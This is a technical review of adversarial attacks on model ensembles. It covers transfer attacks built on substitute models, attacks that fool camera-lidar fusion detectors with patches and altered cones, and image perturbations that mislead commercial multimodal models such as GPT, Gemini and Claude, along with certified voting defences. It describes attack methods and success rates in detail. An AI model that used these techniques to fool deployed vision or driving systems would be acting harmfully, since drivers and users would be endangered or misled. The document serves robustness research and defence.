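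Choosing one member at random does better than a plurality vote only when the attacker can fool enough members to win the vote but not all of them. For example, if an attack fools four of six members into the same wrong label, the vote is wrong, while a random choice is right one time in three. Random choice therefore suits an ensemble whose members mostly fail together, as long as one wrong answer does limited harm and the attacker can't try again.

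## Attack experiments that use substitute models

An attacker who lacks the weights of an ensemble's members can't compute the members' gradients. The attacker can instead use the gradients of their own substitute models to make one image that fools all of them, and hope that it also fools the hidden ensemble.

Attackers use several substitutes because a noise pattern that fools all of them is more likely to fool the hidden model too. Suppose a tenth of the noise patterns an attacker might find exploit a weakness that most models share, and each of these has a 90% chance of fooling any given model. The rest exploit quirks of particular models, and each has a 20% chance of fooling any given model, independently of the others. A random pattern then has a 27% chance of fooling the hidden model. That chance rises to 43% if the pattern has already fooled one substitute, and to 88% if it has fooled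 four.

Real attacks do less well than this, for two reasons. First, if the four substitutes have the same quirks, fooling all four is hardly better evidence than fooling one. Second, the attacker searches for noise that fools these four, and may find noise that exploits a separate quirk in each instead of a common weakness. The noise then overfits the substitutes. Varied substitutes help with both problems, which fits the advice Yao and colleagues drew from their theory.

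### Averaging the substitutes, and attempts to improve on it

The attacker has to combine the substitutes' outputs into one loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that substitute $i$ gives to the true label $y$, and $z_i$ its raw scores before the softmax. With $N$ substitutes, the usual choices are

$$L_{\text{loss}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\log p_i,\qquad L_{\text{prob}}=-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big),\qquad L_{\text{raw}}=-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\frac1N\sum_i z_i\Big).$$

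*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks, credits the probability version to Liu and colleagues and the other two to Dong and colleagues.

The choice of what to average affects which substitute most influences the attack. Averaging losses gives more weight to models that are already fooled, as it does in white-box attacks on an ensemble. In the earlier example, with one model still right at $p=0.999$ and one already fooled at $p=0.01$, the fooled model has about 990 times as much influence. With two classes, averaging probabilities cuts this to about 10 times, and averaging raw scores gives the two models equal influence. This may be why Dong and colleagues found raw scores the most effective, as *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports. With raw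 scores, however, the attack can lower the average by pushing one substitute very far while another stays right.

Later methods kept several fixed substitutes and changed how the attack uses them. SVRE (2022) uses a variance-reduction technique from model training. The substitutes' gradients point in different directions, so an attack that follows them one after another zigzags. SVRE corrects each step to steady the direction. AdaEA (2023) adjusts each substitute's weight during the attack and reduces the differences between the substitutes' gradients. SMER (2024) attacks the substitutes one at a time in random order and uses reinforcement learning to set their weights.

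*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the Common Weakness Attack (CWA). As Wang and colleagues summarise it, CWA looks for noise where the loss is flat and the substitutes' optima lie close together. The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible images, with the hidden model's landscape a slightly shifted copy of a substitute's. An image on a broad plateau probably keeps its effect after a small shift, while one on a narrow peak may lose it. The hidden model's peak is also more likely to be nearby if the substitutes' peaks are close to each other.

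### Turning one ViT into many classifiers

An attacker may not need several models. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) started from an odd result. Noise made with MIM on the smallest DeiT, which has 5 million parameters, fooled a large ViT 63.8% of the time, but noise made on DeiT-B, which has 86 million, fooled it only 57.5% of the time. Either the larger model's features transferred badly, or the attack made poor use of them.

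They suspected the attack. A standard attack raises the loss at the end of the network, where the classification head reads the class token, but every block of a ViT also outputs a class token. Applying the same head $g$ after each block $f_1,\dots,f_n$ gives $n$ classifiers from one model:

$$F_k(x)=g\left(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\right),\qquad k=1,\dots,n.$$

The attacker increases a joint loss over all of these classifiers to cause errors in as many of them as possible. Noise that disturbs the class information at every depth is less likely to depend on the details of the last few layers.

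In the DeiT models, the first six classifiers had near-zero accuracy because training had fitted the head only to the last block. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small "token refinement" module after each block. It puts the patch tokens back into their 14 × 14 grid, runs a convolution over them and averages the result into one vector. It also passes the class token through a separate linear layer, then adds the two results. The researchers trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on a single GPU.

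The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and let the noise change each pixel's brightness by at most 16 steps out of 255. The table shows the share of images for which noise made on DeiT-B changed the target model's label. DIM is MIM with the image randomly resized and padded before each gradient calculation, and TnT is another transformer.

| Attack on DeiT-B | BiT-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-L | TnT |
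|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 37.0% | 44.7% | 57.5% | 70.8% |
| MIM, all blocks | 45.3% | 54.3% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| MIM, all blocks, refined | 61.6% | 70.2% | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| DIM | 56.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 74.0% |
| DIM, all blocks | 73.0% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| DIM, all blocks, refined | 80.1% | 84.9% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

Against BiT-50, a CNN, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 80.1%. Random resizing, which is not specific to transformers, accounts for 19 of those 43 percentage points. Attacking all the blocks accounts for 17 and refinement for 7.

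Naseer and colleagues conclude that the low transfer was due only to weak attacks. I think this is mostly right for noise made on ViTs. With the full method, larger DeiT models became better sources for attacking BiT-50 (62.1% from the smallest model, 76.1% from the middle one, 80.1% from DeiT-B), as we'd expect if the large models had useful features all along. But DIM noise made on VGG-19, an older CNN, still fooled ViT-L only 16.9% of the time, and the paper proposes nothing to improve the transfer of noise made on CNNs.

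The noise also reduced the accuracy of the detector DETR. Its average precision on COCO was 38.5 without an attack, 22.9 under MIM noise from DeiT-B, and 11.1 under the refined DIM attack. The attacker optimised only classification losses, on a model never trained to locate objects, so DETR's different task and head gave it little protection here.

### Randomising the substitutes

Cao and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on combining fixed substitutes when the substitutes themselves could be improved. Their attack uses four transformers (ViT-B/16, PiT-B, a DeiT-B and Visformer-S) and makes three randomised versions of each. Noise that works on all these versions can't rely on any one path through a substitute. The first version switches off each attention head with probability $\tau$. The second multiplies every attention score by a random factor between $s-\xi$ and $s+\xi$.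 The third shuffles the features in the small networks that follow attention and blends a share $\rho$ of the shuffled features into the originals.

Cao and colleagues tune the amount of randomness, because too little changes nothing and too much leaves a model that no longer recognises anything. They randomise one substitute, use it to generate noise, and measure how often that noise fools the other three. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, then picks the settings with the highest success rate. The other three substitutes stand in for the unseen target, much as a validation set stands in for unseen data.

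The attack raises a weighted sum of the substitutes' losses. If $L_i$ is the current loss of substitute $i$, summed over its random versions, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^2}{\sum_j(L_{\max}/L_j)^2}.$$

With two substitutes whose losses are 4 and 1, the second gets 94% of the weight. The attack therefore concentrates on models it hasn't fooled yet. The last change increases the step size from 1.6 to 4.8 brightness levels per iteration, with ten iterations and a total change of at most 16 levels.

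On 1,000 ImageNet images, the full method fooled the ViT targets 98.4% of the time on average and the CNN targets 88.3% of the time. It beat SMER, the best earlier method, by 4.6 points on ViTs and 15.3 points on CNNs. The figures listed for an eighth CNN-type target, a hybrid with some attention layers, equal the average of the other seven in every row, so they are probably a mislabelled average. The results for an adversarially trained ViT are also suspicious, because every method, including plain averaging, fooled it between 97.4% and 98.0% of the time. Such a small difference between attacks suggests a problem with that model or its set-up.

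The comparison is not entirely fair because the rival methods kept the smaller step size. Tripling the step size alone raised plain averaging from 48.1% to 65.5% on the CNNs. At the smaller step size, the randomised and reweighted substitutes still reached 81.0%, so about 8 points of their 15.3-point lead over SMER don't depend on the larger step. It is unknown how much SMER would gain from the larger step.

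Tuning took about 40 minutes and was done once. The attack itself took about 44 minutes, compared with 126 for SMER and under 7 for plain averaging.

### Attacking the parts of the image that a model ignores

An attacker who expects a mixed ensemble needs adversarial noise that works on both ViTs and CNNs. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, observed that the two families tend to rely on different parts of an image. When they replaced the areas that mattered most to ResNet-18 with random noise, the accuracy of other CNNs fell by up to 30%, but that of ViTs fell by no more than 10%. Each family may therefore rely on areas that the other ignores.

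Their attack, NAMEA, takes two gradients for each update. For the first, it runs an ordinary attack for 16 small steps, each on a randomly chosen substitute. For the second, it finds the area that matters most to the current substitute, covers it with random noise, and computes the gradient from what remains. This forces the substitute to use evidence it would normally neglect. If $M$ is a mask with 1 in the important area and 0 elsewhere, the combined gradient is

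$$g=g_{\text{ordinary}}+(1-M)\odot g_{\text{covered}}.$$

NAMEA uses only the ordinary gradient inside the important area and both gradients outside it. The "attention" comes from Grad-CAM, which maps how strongly image regions support a label. Grad-CAM works for CNNs as well as ViTs, and its attention isn't the same as self-attention. NAMEA also strengthens gradients from the middle layers of CNNs and weakens the smallest gradient channels in ViTs, but removing this part reduced performance by only 2 points.

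The substitute models were two small ViTs and two CNNs, and the targets were nine transformers and eight CNNs. The perturbation budget was 8 brightness steps, half of what Naseer and Cao allowed. The table gives average success rates for two basic attacks, PGD (without a random start) and DIM.

| Method | ViTs, PGD | CNNs, PGD | ViTs, DIM | CNNs, DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.3% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 63.5% |
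| SMER | 32.6% | 38.7% | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| NAMEA | 46.7% | 51.0% | 77.5% | 83.7% |

Momentum and resizing matter more than the choice of ensemble method. Adding them to SMER raises its success on ViTs by about 40 points, while switching from SMER to NAMEA with both already in use adds 5. NAMEA also computes at least 320 gradients per image, compared with 40 for plain averaging over four substitutes in ten iterations.

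Zou and colleagues tested whether using gradients from two altered copies of an image helps simply because there are two. When they replaced the covered copy with a randomly rearranged one, success rates fell, which supports the idea behind the attack. Leaving out the covered copy altogether lowered the success rate by 9.2 points.

The averages don't show how much success rates varied between targets. The strongest version of the attack fooled DeiT-B 86.5% of the time but Swin-B only 54.1%. One of the substitutes was a small DeiT, and none used windowed attention like Swin's, so an ensemble may still gain some robustness from a member that is unlike the substitutes.

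### Which gains survive a like-for-like test

Each of these papers used its own substitutes, budget and comparison attacks. Wang and colleagues instead ran eight ensemble attacks under the same conditions, with four CNNs as substitutes, ten iterations and a budget of 16 brightness steps. They tested the noise on those four CNNs, four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Their published averages cover all 13 models, including the substitutes, which nearly every attack fools. The first two columns below separate out the models the attacker didn't have.

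| Attack | Four transformers | Five defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.4% | 50.4% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% | 67.1% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% | 74.1% |

Wang and colleagues write that methods which adjust weights or gradients, such as SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER, outperform plain averaging, but their own figures hardly support this. On the published average, AdaEA is 0.3 points ahead, and the other three do worse than plain averaging. MBA, which clearly performs best, changes the substitutes. It fine-tunes them to get an approximate probability distribution over their weights, then draws varied versions from it. This result agrees with Cao and colleagues' argument that the substitutes matter more than how an attacker combines them.

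SVRE outperformed plain averaging by much more in Cao and colleagues' experiments than in the benchmark. With momentum, they measured success rates on CNNs of 80.9% for SVRE and 57.9% for plain averaging. In their set-up, plain averaging fooled two of its own four substitutes less than 80% of the time, while in the benchmark it fooled every substitute at least 99.4% of the time. SVRE's advantage may come largely from the extra gradient steps it takes in each iteration, which help when the basic attack still often fails on its substitutes. The benchmark used only CNNs as substitutes, so weighting could also matter more for transformers or mixed sets.

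Naseer and colleagues' self-ensemble averaged 54.6% over the same 13 models. Several later attacks on a single ViT did better, and the best reached 75.6%. The comparison has no plain attack on the same ViT, so it doesn't show how much the self-ensemble adds. Wang and colleagues didn't test ViT-EnsembleAttack or NAMEA, so neither has had this kind of independent check.

In the benchmark, plain MIM noise made on one ResNet-50 fooled the four transformers 22.8% of the time on average. OPS, an attack that averages gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed copies of the image, raised this to 94.8% with the same ResNet-50. No attack in the table that used four substitutes came near that rate. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks of different types, since an attacker can combine them and they need very different amounts of computation. Still, the OPS result is hard to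 reconcile with the idea that noise made on CNNs rarely fools transformers. The low CNN-to-transformer rates that Mahmood and colleagues measured may reflect the attacks of 2021 as much as the models.

### Forcing the same wrong label

All the rates so far count any wrong label as a success. An attacker trying to win a plurality vote would like the members to agree on the same wrong label, which is much harder to achieve without their weights. In the benchmark's targeted tests, plain averaging over CNN substitutes made each of the four transformers give the attacker's chosen label less than 1% of the time.

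L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, ran for 300 iterations with a single ResNet-50 as the substitute model. It made ViT give the attacker's chosen label on 41.5% of images, PiT on 75.3%, Swin on 84.3% and Visformer on 93.6%.

These figures put a lower limit on joint failure. They add up to 294.7%, so on average 2.95 of the four transformers gave the attacker's label. If at least three did so on a share $q$ of the images, the average can't exceed $4q+2(1-q)$, so $q$ is at least 47%. On at least that share of the images, a plurality vote among the four transformers would have returned the attacker's label, although the attacker had used none of them. Nobody in the study ran such a vote, but this limit holds however the failures overlap. The result does depend on the budget of 16 steps, which is large for noise that is supposed to be faint.

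### The defender's best case

Mahmood and colleagues report the most encouraging results for an ensemble. They ran both of their black-box attacks on an ensemble that chooses at random between a ViT-L-16 and a large BiT model. Against RayS, an attack that uses only the returned label and was allowed 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on the three datasets was 98.2%, 92.8% and 85.4%, respectively, close to the best available at the time.

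The attacker with all the training data used a ViT-B-32, trained on the ensemble's outputs, as the substitute. The two-model ensemble still classified 57% of the attacked images correctly, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. CNN-based substitutes produced less effective attacks. Mahmood and colleagues ran this test only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation it required.

The gain against RayS probably has two causes. The members have different weaknesses, and the random choice between them makes the answers unreliable. An attack like RayS searches for the point at which the label changes, but if an image fools only one of the two members, the same query returns a wrong label half the time. An attacker who knows this can repeat each query. If only one member is fooled, five repetitions all return a wrong label only one time in 32, so five wrong labels in a row are good evidence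 that both are fooled. Repeating every query five times leaves 2,000 different images to try within the budget of 10,000 queries, which may or may not be enough. The reported gains don't show how much each cause contributes.

The 57% robust accuracy also looks too high given the paper's own transfer rates. Noise made on an ordinary ViT-B-32, with the same pretraining as the attacker's substitute, fooled ViT-L-16 75.5% of the time and the BiT model 62.0% of the time. If one attack achieved both rates, a random choice between the two models would be wrong on about 69% of images, leaving a robust accuracy of 31%. The actual robust accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the paper reports the best of three attacks for each pair of models. This attacker needs only public pretrained weights and the training data, and sends no queries. Perhaps training on the ensemble's labels produced a worse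 substitute, or the attack used on that substitute transfers poorly.

By the same calculation, the defender does better on ImageNet. Among the paper's other models, the ViT-L-16 for 224-pixel images is the best source of adversarial noise. Its noise would fool a defense that picks randomly between the 512-pixel ViT and the BiT model about 46% of the time.

None of the newer papers examined here tests its attack on this ensemble. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on similar models, tested one at a time. Naseer and colleagues' refined attack from DeiT-B fooled BiT-50 on 80.1% of images and ViT-L on 78.9%, so a random choice between the two models would fail on 79.5% of images, and both would fail together on at least 59%. With half the budget, NAMEA fooled a BiT-50 on 86.0% of images and ViT-B on 72.7%, which gives a failure rate of about 79% for a random choice and at least 58.7% for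 both together. However, Zou and colleagues tested NAMEA on one randomly chosen photograph per class, and the models may have misclassified some of these without any attack.

Mahmood and colleagues used much larger BiT models than the ones in these tests, and their ViT for 512-pixel images was the hardest of their ViTs to fool with attacks made on other models. Their ensemble's robust accuracy on ImageNet might therefore exceed 20%. I still expect it to be well below the 54% implied by the 2021 transfer rates, because attacks made on a single substitute model have improved so much since then.

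## Tests on driving sensors and commercial image models

Most of the attacks described so far targeted research models that all took the same image as input. A self-driving car should be harder to fool because it often combines cameras with lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. A printed pattern changes what a camera records but barely affects lidar.

Whether the car gets this benefit depends on how it fuses the sensors. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, run a separate detector on each sensor and combine the detections with fixed rules. Newer research models merge the sensors' features before detection, so they use a shared head.

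### How the two streams merge

One network turns the camera images into feature vectors, and another does the same for the lidar points. Some models project both sets of vectors onto a bird's-eye view of the scene and join them there. Others use cross-attention, which works like self-attention except that the queries come from one set of features and the keys and values from the other. A transformer then processes the merged features. Each of its queries represents a possible object and collects the information used to predict a box, a label and a confidence score.

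Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a small linear model to explain how an attack on the camera spreads. If $a_j$ are the camera features and $b_j$ the lidar features, each merged feature is

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}a_j+\sum_j v_{ij}b_j.$$

A patch that changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$ changes every $c_i$ by $w_{i1}\Delta$. The lidar features are still correct, but later layers receive only the mixture.

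*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) attacked a multi-camera detector in which tokens from one view attend to all the other views. Altering only some of the views was enough to fool the detector.

### A patch that only the camera can see

Lidar contributes most of the fusion models' accuracy, so the camera looks like a poor target at first. DeepInteraction, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, has a mean average precision (mAP, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1) of 0.692 with lidar alone and 0.699 with both sensors.

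Cheng and colleagues had full access to six fusion models and used recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They first looked for the parts of the image where an attack would do most harm. They optimised noise over the whole image together with a mask that controlled the noise's strength, and penalised large mask values so that the mask stayed high only where the noise lowered detection scores most. In four models, the most vulnerable areas were mainly the objects themselves. In the other two, both called BEVFusion but published by separate teams, the vulnerable areas covered the whole scene.

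They then tested two patch placements. A 2 × 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of a stationary car, was meant to hide everything nearby. A one-metre square on the back of the vehicle ahead was meant to hide only that vehicle. The table gives values before and after each attack.

| Model | Image network | Patch on road: mAP | Patch on vehicle: its detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | ResNet | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
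| DeepInteraction | ResNet | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | ResNet | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | CNN | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Swin | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | Swin | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |

The road patch harmed only the two models with a Swin transformer as their image network. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the wider reach of self-attention. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet-50, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects, so they recommend ResNet. They base this advice on a map of vulnerable areas for one retrained model, which is weaker evidence than repeating the road attack would have given.

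The patch on the vehicle pushed the average scores of all six designs below 0.3, the confidence at which the study counts a detection as valid. DeepInteraction gains less than one point of mAP from its camera, yet it lost 83% of its detection score. A sensor's contribution to accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Similarly, the fragile CLIP encoder caused its robust partner to fail.

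Lidar helped a little. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, lost 90% of its score for the patched vehicle, while the fusion models lost an average of 79%. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) also found that fusion models did better than camera-only ones under white-box attacks with patches placed in 3D.

The samples were small, with one recorded scene for each placement, although the test frames were not the ones used to optimise the patch. For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch, photographed it with a phone in a scene arranged to match the dataset, and replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with the photographs. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but the test was only partly physical because the lidar data still came from the original drive.

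Distance limits the road patch too. A larger, 3 × 5 metre version cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres, and almost nothing at 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about two thirds of a second, so the danger is mostly to cars that are waiting or moving slowly. The patch on a vehicle worked from further away. At 15 metres in a simulator, a one-metre square lowered DeepInteraction's score from 0.655 to 0.146.

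Cheng and colleagues did not attack a system that fuses finished detections. In such a system, a camera patch would affect only the camera's detector, so the two sensors' detections would conflict, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the system gives each sensor.

### One object that misleads both sensors

An attacker can avoid this disagreement by making both detectors miss the object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021; not the ViT-EnsembleAttack group) did this by changing an object's shape, which alters both its camera image and the points that lidar measures.

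The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated what each sensor would record. They then used gradients from both detectors to decide how to move the points on the object's surface. Lidar detectors sort points into cells, and this step blocks the gradients because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. The researchers replaced this abrupt change with a smooth approximation, much as Yu and colleagues did to attack a vote.

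An attack counted as successful only if the camera detector and the lidar detector both missed the object. Such an attack defeats any rule that combines finished detections, even one that reports everything either sensor finds. The tests covered four pairings of detectors, with lidar models from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5 and camera models from Apollo 5.5 and YOLO v3. For each object and pairing, Cao, Wang and colleagues used 100 recorded road scenes in which the system always detected the normal object. Both detectors missed the adversarial cones and benches in every scene, and the toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes.

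The surface points moved by about 3.4 cm on average. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. An altered shape made for one pairing also worked against the others about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited. In a test with a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the Apollo 2.5 lidar model missed a 75 cm altered cube in 107 of 108 frames, while it detected a normal cube in 84 of 99. Cao, Wang and colleagues then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together only in miniature, with a cone printed at less than a sixth of full size on a paper road. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, and the system detected the normal cone at 19. The positions all lay within a 6 cm square, so they weren't fully independent. Even if they had been, 18 of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 70% to 97%.

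In a driving simulator, Apollo 5.0 hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one. The missed detection can therefore cause a crash in simulation, but nobody tested the full attack on a moving car.

### Later attacks and defences

The study by Cao, Wang and colleagues predates most of the transformer-based fusion models in the table above. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of work. They insert an altered traffic cone into recorded camera and lidar data from nuScenes to attack BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. They also attack the camera-only BEVFormer.

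These detectors use both current and past observations. BEVFusion, for example, receives the latest lidar sweep and nine earlier ones, so a cone hidden only in the latest sweep may still show up in the others. Cui and colleagues therefore keep the cone fixed in the world and recompute what lidar would have recorded from each earlier position of the car. They made one cone for each detector, used it at many locations, and report that the cones effectively suppressed detection in all three models.

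This extends the 2021 result to transformer-based fusion, at least in simulation with full access to the model. But a fusion model gives one combined score, so a low score doesn't show that each sensor alone would have missed the cone. The altered cone also appears in only one of the six camera views.

Adding a third kind of sensor may not solve the problem. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar together with a single object. The defences it lists for fusion models include adversarial training from 2022 and a 2026 method that moderates the inputs while the system runs.

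In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), camouflage lowered the detection score of BEVFormer, a model without lidar, from 0.618 to 0.191. Adversarial training brought the score back to 0.615. Measuring how much of this recovery would last requires an adaptive attack, with new camouflage designed against the retrained model.

A system can also compare its sensors and flag any lidar object that no camera detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which uses mirrors to add or remove objects in lidar data, points out that darkness and obstructed views cause similar mismatches without any attack. A strict check would therefore produce many false alarms, but loosening it might let the attack go undetected. The check would not help if an attacker made the lidar and camera detect the same false object, the kind of coordinated spoofing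 that *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies.

### Images that mislead commercial models

Commercial models that answer questions about images offer another test outside the usual benchmarks. A customer might send one picture to models from three companies and accept the majority answer. The attacker doesn't have the models' weights but can use open CLIP-type encoders as substitutes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP vision transformers to build an attack. It adds noise to an image so that the vectors the encoders produce for it resemble those for a different target image. Each of the 300 steps uses a random crop covering at least half of the image, so that the noise carries recognisable details of the target instead of a vague overall similarity. No pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

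The researchers had each commercial model describe the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 images, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at the same settings. It succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

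The threshold of 0.3 is lenient because the judge's instructions assign scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme, and scores of 0.5 or higher to those that share the same main subject. A larger test with 1,000 images shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Minimum similarity | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
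| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Unrelated descriptions rarely passed the lenient threshold, since an older attack scored only 0% to 2% by the same standard. The researchers also labelled the 100 target images with keywords by hand and had GPT-4o check the descriptions for those keywords. At least half of the target image's keywords appeared in 54% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 53% of Gemini's.

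These rates don't count another kind of damage. When earlier attacks failed to plant the target, the models often called the image "blurry" or "abstract". One of those attacks had this effect in 76% of its failures on Gemini 2.0. A model that can't describe the image may be no use in a vote, even though the attack counts as a failure.

The attack depended on different substitute models for different companies' models. When Li and colleagues left out the largest CLIP encoder, the success rate fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini. Leaving out ViT-B/32 hardly affected the results on those two models but cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to 3%. An attacker who wants one image to work on several companies' models therefore seems to need varied substitutes.

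Shared vision encoders may explain some of the transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the same CLIP encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have encoders of their own. In tests on open models, Malik and colleagues found that transfer depended mainly on the vision encoder, not the language model, and was limited between groups of encoders. The closed models' encoders are not public, so the high rates could come from similar encoders, similar training data or both.

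Attacks still work on newer models. In May, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported better results than earlier transfer attacks on closed models, in tests that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in their reasoning modes. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model.

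In that comparison, the better of the two earlier attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, while the new one succeeded 55.7% of the time, so here too a low rate may only reflect a weak attack. Results are also hard to compare over time because companies update and withdraw their models, and each study uses its own images and criteria.

### How many companies' models one image misleads

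*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives direct examples of joint failure from tests published that October. The researchers submitted altered images through the models' ordinary browser interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a Gemini 3.5 model and a GPT-5 model (GPT-5.5 according to some captions) all described an altered panda as a dog. All three also saw elephants in a picture of pizza. These are selected examples, so they show that one image can mislead three companies' models, but not how often this happens.

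If every model received the same altered images, the separate success rates put bounds on how often the models failed together. In the 1,000-image test by Li and colleagues, at least 86.8% + 76.3% − 100% = 63.1% of the images must have misled both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by the lenient standard. The attack pushes every model towards the same target, so two of three votes would go to related false descriptions. The share that also misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anywhere from zero to 19.4%. If the descriptions must share a main subject (a score of 0.5), the guaranteed overlap between GPT-4o and Gemini drops to 5.8%.

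The images misled the five models tested in October 2026 at an average rate of 66.7%, or 3.34 models per image. By the calculation used earlier for L2T's targeted attacks, at least 17% of the images misled four or more of the five. Only three of the models come from OpenAI, so each of those images misled models from at least two companies. The true share may be much higher, and the researchers could find it by counting how many models each image misled.

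## Simulated attacks on the vote itself

All the attacks described so far alter an image or an object, and the experimenter then measures how many members fail. In a simulation, the experimenter can choose that number. The experimenter leaves the images unchanged, replaces some members' answers with wrong ones, and measures how often the fusion rule still returns the right label. This tests the strength of the fusion rule separately from that of the members, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could produce those wrong answers.

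### How many false votes a plurality can absorb

The winner's lead is the number of votes by which it beats the runner-up. If an attacker moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by 2. Moving the vote to a third label shrinks it by only 1, as *Run-Off Election* (2023) notes in one of its proofs. Since one changed vote can't cost more than 2, $k$ changed votes shrink the lead by at most $2k$. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is certain to stand whenever

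$$n_1-n_2>2k.$$

If the winning label leads by exactly $2k$ votes, the attacker can force a tie. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered label, so its guarantee still holds at a lead of $2k$ if the winner has the lower number. Breaking ties by confidence does not provide this guarantee if the attacker can also raise the confidence of the false labels.

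A unanimous vote among six members survives any two changes, which leave it at 4–2, but three changes make it 3–3. Six members therefore cannot guarantee the result against three compromised members. Five members also survive two changes (3–2), so the sixth adds nothing to the guarantee. Surviving three changes takes seven members. With detectors, missed objects weaken the vote further, because if only four of the six detect an object, two changed votes are enough for a tie.

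The guarantee is useful only if something limits $k$. To defend against attackers who tamper with training data, Levine and Feizi split the data into separate parts and train one member on each, so an inserted image can affect only one vote. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against nine inserted or removed training images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, split the pixels among the members instead. Their median guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers 13 altered pixels, however large the alterations.

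*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) applies the rule to ViTs and visible patches. A single ViT classifies each ImageNet photograph 224 times, each time using only a column 19 pixels wide, and each result counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of these columns, so the guarantee needs a lead of more than 100 votes. With ViT-B, the vote was right on 69.3% of clean images, and both right and guaranteed on 38.3%.

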